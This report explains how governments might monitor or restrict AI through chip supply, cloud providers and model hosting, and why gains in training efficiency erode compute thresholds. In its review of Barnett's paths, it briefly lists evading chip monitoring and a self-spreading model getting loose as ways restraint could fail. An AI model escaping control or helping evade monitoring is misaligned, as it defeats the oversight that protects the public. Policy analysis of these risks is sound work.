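# Enforcing AI rules through cloud providers, model distributors and chip sales, and why each control weakens as AI becomes more efficient

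## Where AI systems can be observed, verified or restricted

An AI system such as a chatbot is software, but building one takes thousands of specialised processors (AI chips), data centres to house and power them, and factories to make them. A small number of companies supply most of this equipment. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI, or to stop someone from building it, can therefore place duties on the suppliers instead of looking for every builder and user. Policy writers call a stage of the supply chain a chokepoint when it has so few firms that a rule applied to them reaches most users. The possible chokepoints are the sale of AI chips, the rental of computing power by cloud providers, and the distribution of finished models by firms and websites.

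Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power, or compute, is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Chips are physical objects that very few companies make, whereas people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models.

### Training, inference and weights

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the costly process that sets them. The developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions slightly. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Engineers measure the computation used for both in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

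Two rules of thumb give a sense of scale. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. Inference takes about two operations for each weight and each token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as 45 billion such answers. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed in a number format common in training, and large training runs get perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in 26 days, and a single one would need about 700 years. But two H100s have enough memory to run the finished model. Training at this scale is a large industrial project,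 so it is much harder to hide than running one copy of the model.

After training, a developer's control over a model depends on where the weights go. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers or a partner's, and users send in questions and get answers back. The developer can log the questions, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

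### One model's path along the supply chain

Large language models run on chips made with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. These machines perform photolithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to transfer a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company with a commercial EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The United States pressed the Dutch government to block a sale to China in 2019, and no EUV machine has gone there since. ASML also holds 98.7% of the market for the best machines of the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which can make chips as advanced as the 7-nanometre class. TSMC of Taiwan reached that class in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nanometres.

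China is trying to build both EUV and DUV lithography machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that a Chinese EUV prototype has yet to produce a chip, and that China makes five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines around the mid 2030s and of Chinese EUV machines around the late 2030s. They base these dates on ASML's history, the only precedent for EUV, so the forecast could be off by years in either direction.

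ASML's machine goes to a chip factory, most likely one of TSMC's. TSMC took 72.5% of world revenue from contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, and SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, had 5.4%. These shares cover all chips, including cheap ones for televisions and laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at about 90%, based on sources from 2021 and 2022.

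TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and the designer of AI chips is usually Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of all AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. Curl and Rozenshtein give Nvidia 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, but that figure is older and may miss chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres. A rule that bound only Nvidia would today leave out less than 40% of the world's AI compute, and adding two or three more firms would cover nearly all of it.

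A server maker then mounts the chips in racks. Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, told CNBC that Foxconn has about 40% of the world market for AI servers and could reach 50% within a few years, according to 凤凰网's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场* (2026), a Chinese news report. The biggest customers deal directly with such manufacturers. Smaller ones often buy through distributors and resellers, and each resale puts another company between the chip's designer and its final user. This makes it harder to notice diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it.

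Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power on paper, and its data do not cover every owner.

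A rule for cloud providers would reach less than the 71%, because a company can own chips without renting them out. Meta has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and uses much of it to choose the posts and advertisements on its own sites. Google has about a quarter and assigns roughly half of that to its cloud business. According to Epoch AI, the five companies also accounted for only about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025.

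AI developers often rent their computing power from other companies. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the AI compute then in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world total. The rest goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and uses such as recommender systems, image generation and biology. These estimates are tentative because only OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres.

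Computing power may not stay so dispersed. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of world compute and expand a third faster than everyone else, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Companies also change roles. In 2026 xAI, itself a developer, agreed to rent an entire data centre of some 300,000 H100-equivalents to its competitor Anthropic. For this reason, Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to base rules on the function a company performs rather than the type of company it is.

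Finally, developers release the model to users. They offer a closed model as a remote service, either directly or through a cloud provider that hosts it under contract. They upload an open-weight model to a hosting site. The best known is run by the American company Hugging Face, and Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. There are few large hosting sites, but their position is weaker than ASML's or TSMC's, because the same weights work just as well from any other server or a disk, while only ASML supplies EUV machines.

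Further down this chain, a regulator generally has to deal with more firms, and those firms know more about how their products are used. A chatbot operator can read a user's question, but a chip seller cannot tell from an order whether the chips are for a weapons programme or a climate model. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore call chip controls among the bluntest available, and consider them useful mainly when a regulator cannot realistically monitor every user or when the users are abroad.

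### Seeing, checking and blocking

A regulator can want different things from a chokepoint, and the legal powers that deliver one of them may be useless for another.

Observing an activity means learning that it is going on. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total capacity to the US government. Such a rule relies on the government's power to demand information. It takes little effort from either side, but it depends on people reporting honestly.

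Verification establishes whether a particular statement is true, such as a developer's declaration that no training run in a given building exceeded a given size. It requires evidence that the developer cannot easily falsify, from an inspector in the building, a third party's records or the chip itself. Researchers have proposed on-chip components that would report large training runs to a regulator without revealing the developer's methods. Curl and Rozenshtein say this proposal still needs technical research, and compare it with the verification that made nuclear weapons agreements possible. A law that only requires companies to report would not be enough, because someone must also have the right to enter the building or dictate how the chip is built.

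Blocking means preventing an activity. US export controls on AI chips do this by making some sales illegal without a government licence. The state needs the legal authority to forbid these sales, and customs officers, investigators and courts to enforce the rule. It does not need to know anything about the model the buyer plans to train or run.

In practice, these powers depend on each other. A ban deters few people if nobody can see violations, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime showing that the certainty of getting caught matters far more than the size of the penalty. They suggest that spending on detection may deter more violations than raising fines. Sastry and colleagues divide the subject slightly differently, into visibility, enforcement and allocation, where allocation means influence over who gets compute and for what. A government can use allocation without banning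 anything, for example by subsidising computing time for universities.

### The rules that use these points

Several laws and orders already impose duties based on how much compute is used to train a model or how powerful a chip is. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Developer notifies the European Commission, assesses and reduces serious risks, and reports serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; the Act's timetable gives the Commission power to fine from August 2026 |
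| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Developer reports critical safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; also clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | Developer or cluster owner reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023, repealed January 2025 |
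| US chip export controls | Performance of the chip, and its destination | Seller obtains a licence | Since October 2022, with repeated changes |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest by arguing that its model does not pose the risks in question, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's attorney general can sue developers for up to $1 million if they fail to report incidents or break their own safety frameworks. The export controls have changed the most. In May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew a broad Biden-era extension of them, and that December it announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more advanced chip than the H100. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein described the policy as still in flux.

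A company may train a model of any size if it meets the duties that apply above each threshold. The leading developers can pass these thresholds quickly. At 40% of full speed, the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would perform 10^26 operations in under two days if all of it were used to train one model.

Smaller developers are a harder problem because a legal threshold stays fixed while the compute needed for a given ability tends to fall as methods improve. Suppose a model takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train this year, and developers then learn to get the same result with half as much. The next company to build it uses 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and has no obligations under California's SB 53, although its model can do everything the earlier one could. The company could also train the model in the same number of days with half as many chips, or use older chips or a cloud provider that regulators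 have not contacted. These efficiency gains weaken controls on chip sales, cloud rental and model distribution in different ways and at different speeds, so each control has to be assessed for how much it still catches and how long that will last.

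## The theory of control through hardware and how efficiency undoes it

The case for governing AI through hardware rests on comparing compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues assess each by how easily an outsider can detect it, deny it to someone (excludability) and measure it (quantifiability), and by how few firms supply it. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data and algorithms no higher than medium on any.

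Most of the difference comes from how easily each can be copied. A chip in use by one customer is unavailable to others, and whoever holds it can disconnect it, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models high for concentration but low for detectability, so a regulator can find a model's developer and still miss copies of the model.

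### How well the four properties hold

It is much easier to detect a large computing cluster than to determine what it is running. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can usually see the building that houses it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false alarm rate. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

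A supplier's ability to exclude users depends on who has the chip. A cloud provider keeps its chips and can cut off a customer at any time. A chipmaker can refuse a sale, but after delivery the buyer decides who uses the chip. Export controls rely on someone being able to check on the buyer later and detect chips diverted through third countries, and Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

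Chips are easy to count, and their speed is on the specification sheet. The compute used to train a particular model is harder to verify, and regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Even a correct figure doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a more modest use, which is to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, because regulators can know the figure before the model exists.

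A filter based on training compute can miss narrow models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, according to Sastry and colleagues. That is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and below even the threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biology.

Concentration is the firmest of the four properties today, but it depends on the market and can change. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to a country gives it a reason to build its own supply chain. Ansari adds that the on-chip meters a treaty would need could take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread widely, about as long as the concentration may last. Low and colleagues forecast Chinese lithography machines in the mid to late 2030s, which would leave just enough time if work on the meters began now.

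Sastry and colleagues also warn that progress in AI weakens control through compute. This control works best when a given ability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and a large computation needs a large data centre. Better algorithms reduce the compute required, cheaper chips lower its price, and techniques for pooling scattered machines could remove the need for a large data centre. They conclude that a given level of ability becomes somewhat less governable every year. The most advanced models may stay governable for longer, because their developers keep using more compute.

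### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turn this distinction into a small formal model. A developer invests a sum of money, i. The price-performance of hardware, f_h, converts the money into a compute budget, b, and the efficiency of the training algorithm, f_a, converts the compute into performance, p:

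b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A capability, such as writing working software, appears once performance is high enough. Hardware and algorithms both improve with time, and their gains multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and the algorithm needs half as many, the cost of a given model falls to a quarter.

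As AI becomes more efficient, the investment needed for a fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training one image classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed investment also buys better performance. This is the performance effect, and it helps the richest developers too.

An example with two developers shows how the effects combine. The large one spends $1 billion on each new model and the small one $10 million. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8. At those rates, a dollar buys about four times as much effective compute each year, counting better algorithms as extra compute. If some ability takes $1 billion to reach today, the large developer has it now, and the small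 one must wait until $10 million buys as much effective compute as $1 billion does today. That takes about 3.3 years, since 4^3.3 is about 100. By then the large developer, still spending $1 billion, is training with about 100 times the effective compute that the ability required.

The delay depends only on the ratio of the two budgets and the yearly gain in efficiency:

delay in years = ln(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

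Someone with $100,000 would wait 6.6 years, and a competitor with half the large developer's budget would wait six months. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the small developer would wait two years.

Large developers have also raised their spending, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate has historically grown about 3.6 times a year. At that pace, the large developer would be spending nearly $70 billion on a model after 3.3 years, almost 7,000 times the small developer's budget. The small developer would still reach the original ability on the same date, but it would be more than six years behind the large developer's latest discoveries.

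### Warning time

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities, such as automating cyberattacks or helping to design a biological weapon, to need high performance. If so, the developers that spend the most will usually develop them first. Before others catch up, these developers can test their models and tell governments what they find, and governments can prepare. Governments might, for instance, require firms that make DNA to screen orders, or get software repaired before weaker models can attack it. The leading developer could also use its better model for defence. That may not work in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

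The model's warning period of three and a half years assumes that every developer must train its own system. Publishing the weights ends the delay at once for anyone with the hardware to run them, and so does stealing them if the thief is the person to worry about. Developers may also overlook an ability until the public is already using the system, by which time part of the warning period has passed. The delay grows if the leader keeps its best algorithms secret, because the cost of matching its system then falls more slowly for a small developer.

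### What diminishing returns change

A hundredfold lead in compute need not mean a large lead in ability. Gundlach and colleagues use a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs, for the relation between compute (C) and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is a minimum, however much compute a developer uses. At the paper's figure of 10^17 operations per dollar, the two developers start with 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

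| | Small developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| After 3.3 years | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| After 6.6 years | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

The gap halves every 3.3 years, even though the large developer has 100 times the compute throughout. Multiplying its spending by 3.6 each year would slow the decline but not stop it, leaving a gap of 0.074 after 3.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that spending more cannot secure a lasting lead under current methods, and that limits on total compute may not keep advanced abilities from becoming common. They call the period of large advantage a "governance window".

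Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. The best models within a fixed price range had narrowed the gap with the best models overall, but a comparison by model size suggested that the gap was constant or growing. The formula describes learning to predict human text, but developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks, and they are unsure whether their result applies to that kind of training.

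The three of them later qualified the claim with a larger group. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The same two models can show both patterns. Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. The longest task it completes half the time is then about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. If that error rate is proportional to the loss above the floor, the large developer's rate is always about half the small developer's. The difference between the two rates shrinks towards zero, but the large developer's model can always handle tasks about twice as long.

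Governments' choice of measure depends on the danger. Once a model is good enough to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement adds little harm. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to reach such abilities eventually, so compute controls can only delay them. But there is no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can hit or how skillfully an attacker can outwit an active defender, so the biggest spender may stay ahead in these abilities.

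Diminishing returns do not change the 3.3-year delay in the example, because both developers need the same effective compute to cross a fixed threshold. But diminishing returns do reduce what the leader can do with its lead, including for defence. They could also shorten future delays, because the leaders may not keep outspending everyone else by as much if extra spending brings in little extra revenue.

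### Barnett's fifteen paths

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. His reference point is an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold, gathers all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, tracks new chips, and restricts research that would make the threshold useless. People could keep using existing models. The aim is to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build such a model, or do either after modification.

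He describes fifteen paths by which such an agreement could become unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators evade chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new production | |
| Training threshold | | Training spreads over many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods arrive, including heavier use of inference |
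| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases or steals its weights; a model that can spread and sustain itself gets out |
| Politics | AI companies block restraint; states refuse inspections; threats against violators lack credibility | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change for the worse | |

Everything in the right-hand column is knowledge or software, which Sastry and colleagues found hard to withhold. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, without a scoring method, but the pattern has a clear reason. Governments can resume inspections or change their policy towards companies, whereas nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known.

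The paths also reinforce each other. When algorithms improve, the threshold has to come down, so inspectors must watch smaller clusters and chips they could once safely ignore. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, control through compute would no longer work. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the top of that range, the small developer in the example would catch up in under 14 months. Barnett accepts that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as hardware, and research limits are much harder to verify. He suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly.

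### Controlling training and controlling inference

Barnett's agreement focuses on training because he thinks controlling inference could be prohibitively difficult. Inspectors can monitor training by looking for a small number of enormous sites. But a finished model runs on a few chips, so to stop people from using it, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, for as long as any copy existed.

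Destroying the model would not solve this, because even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Sastry and colleagues give another reason not to rely on rules about use, which is that one small deployment can do disproportionate damage. This is because once a model has produced a design for a pathogen, the design can circulate without the model. Compute still reveals the largest deployments, since serving a popular model to the public takes thousands of chips.

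The contrast between training and inference may be weakening. Many recent models give better answers when they use more compute on each question. As a rule of thumb, Ord (2025) suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a 10^0.7-fold, or roughly fivefold, increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP. It would be well under the European and Californian thresholds but as capable as models far above them. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping long before such multiples, although developers were quickly raising the limit.

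The same trend makes stolen or published weights less useful, because whoever has them must pay for inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy users may have to rent from cloud providers, which could check their identities. Barnett also allows that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Efficiency gains weaken this protection too. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given ability falls ninefold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase in inference cost would be offset in just over four years.

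In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European, American and British rules based on training compute do not mention inference. He assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen build on technology that large providers already use commercially, but none would be adequate against a capable state running the model on its own behalf.

### Objections to preserving the option of restraint

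Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so governments may notice a point of no return only after passing it. That uncertainty is real, but it is not enough to make his case. The same reasoning would have supported action in any earlier year, and a government could not use it to judge when it has done enough. The case for early action also depends on how much certainty a government wants. A few thousand missing chips could ruin an agreement that must prevent every dangerous training run, but they would matter far less to a government that wanted two more years to prepare its defences. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept lower assurance.

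Opponents doubt that restraint would make the world safer. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, and argues that one would confine safety researchers to outdated models and make a sudden jump in AI ability more likely. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, such a jump could happen if a ban stopped large training runs for 3.3 years while chips and algorithms kept improving, and then collapsed. The large developer could then increase its effective compute a hundredfold in a single step. Barnett's limits on research would reduce this risk but would require a far more intrusive agreement.

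Another danger is that governments never lift their restraints on AI. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett recalls that Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent exit. Peter Barnett, by contrast, worries about losing the power to stop AI.

Some of the most telling doubts come from people who want governments to be ready to act. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the capacity to slow AI down, but its author fears that international restraint would concentrate power and could help authoritarian states gain ground. *Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules may drive development to places with less oversight, and proposes that governments prepare to regulate without yet doing so. Much of Barnett's advice for the present is preparation of this kind. He wants governments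 to track chips, fund monitoring research, require reports on what models can do and talk to China. But he also wants them to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers to cloud services, which would leave even more of the world's compute with a few very large companies.

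## Measurements of how fast training requirements fall

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how quickly the compute needed to train a given ability falls. Researchers estimate that it falls by a factor of anywhere from about 1.5 to about 60 each year. Over three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about three at the lowest rate and more than 200,000 at the highest.

If one training method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of ability and a newer one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the newer method is four times as efficient. A method here means everything a developer can change without using more compute: the network's design, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the choice of training data. A gain of "3 times a year" means the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls to a third in twelve months.

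Researchers estimate how fast training requirements fall by tracking the least compute anyone has used to reach a fixed test score, fitting a statistical formula to many published models, or retraining models with individual innovations removed.

### Tracking the cheapest model

In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source image classifiers to measure how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019, the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 per year.

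The measured rate of decline depends heavily on which score the researcher picks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. At 88% accuracy, close to the best anyone had achieved, it halved every 0.7 months, which would be a reduction of more than 200,000-fold a year.

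*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest prominent estimate for language models. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute, from 2023 to 2025. The compute required falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 using a subjectively weighted average. Allowing for other evidence, MIRI expected the requirement to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

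Each of these lines passes through only a few models, and one implies a gain of about 30,000 times a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains how such figures arise, using the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A line through the two models implies a fivefold gain each month, or 5^12 (about 240 million) a year, even though it reflects only a difference between two companies. Developers also train more deliberately for the tests than they used to, and newer models often use more compute on each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has shifted to inference.

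Still, MIRI measured how soon a latecomer can match an existing ability, which is the right measure for a regulator. A comparison within one company also suggests that the fast rates are not just noise. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of its Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and performed better. That figure leaves out the compute used for any larger model whose outputs helped train the newer one.

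### Fitting a formula to many models

For years the standard figure was 3 times a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which efficiency grows steadily with time:

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of weights, D the amount of training text and t the date in years. The fit supplies the other values, including a and b, the yearly growth rates in how efficiently models use weights and text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the combined rate a + b. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. They found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to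 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, with the requirement falling by a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

The formula treats every developer as equally efficient on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that a developer's choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good its methods are, which the formula does not measure. This could make the estimate too high or too low. Anson Ho, the lead author, calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The formula also covers only pretraining, the main run on a large body of text, and not post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model and train it by trial and error.

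Later work measured ability differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used the length of software tasks a model can complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four existing estimates, giving most weight to the falling compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. In a review of the field for Epoch AI earlier in 2026, Ho gave his best guess, which includes post-training.

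| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues 2025, main method | 6× | 2 to 50 |
| The same study, alternative fit | 20× | 7 to 40 |
| The same study, cheapest model at each score | 10× | 2 to 400 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2 to 40 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10× | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Ho warns that his figure might change from one day to the next. He bases his case for fast progress on several imperfect methods that agree on "several times a year", and on simple comparisons that support the same conclusion. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho derives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from that test. The comparison supports the lower half of his interval better than his central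 estimate of 10 times a year.

### Retraining without the innovations

If training efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two models have broadly similar designs, and Ho doubts that the known changes can explain a factor of a million.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 formula implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including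 published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76.

Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied model size. Around 2017, developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower level, which is harder to reach. Extending that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text contributes another factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400 times, or about 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the 2022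 correction account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The yearly rate can therefore reflect growth in model size as well as new inventions. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer and developers had only trained larger ones, each new model would still have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin than the last, and a statistician would have recorded steady algorithmic progress. The compute budgets of notable models did grow about fourfold a year.

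A developer whose budget stays small gets none of this growth. A gain of 76 times in eleven years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, efficiency does much less to bring an ability within reach of smaller budgets (the access effect). If algorithms improve 1.5 times a year and hardware still improves 1.4 times, a developer spending $10 million on each model needs 6.2 years to match a $1 billion model, nearly twice as long as when algorithms improve 2.8 times a year.

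That probably overstates the delay. The small models in these experiments took around 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, while $10 million buys about 5 × 10^24, enough to get almost all of the transformer's advantage. A developer with that budget already uses transformers, so its progress depends on whether the next innovations work at its scale. Past gains are a poor guide to this because their measured rate depends on which models are compared. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. A series of ever larger models of this kind appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has only a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

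The evidence for scale dependence also has a large gap. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so extrapolating to 2023 budgets means going about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments also did not cover improvements in data or post-training. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the advantage of mixture-of-experts models at 7 and 20 times and found that it grows with compute. If they are right, even more of the progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

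### Better data and distillation

Better training text also raises efficiency, and small developers can often download it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency 12 times and newer designs 3.7 times. Together, they improved it 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large models also have room for mediocre text. If so, better data would help small developers most, unlike the transformer, which helped large ones.

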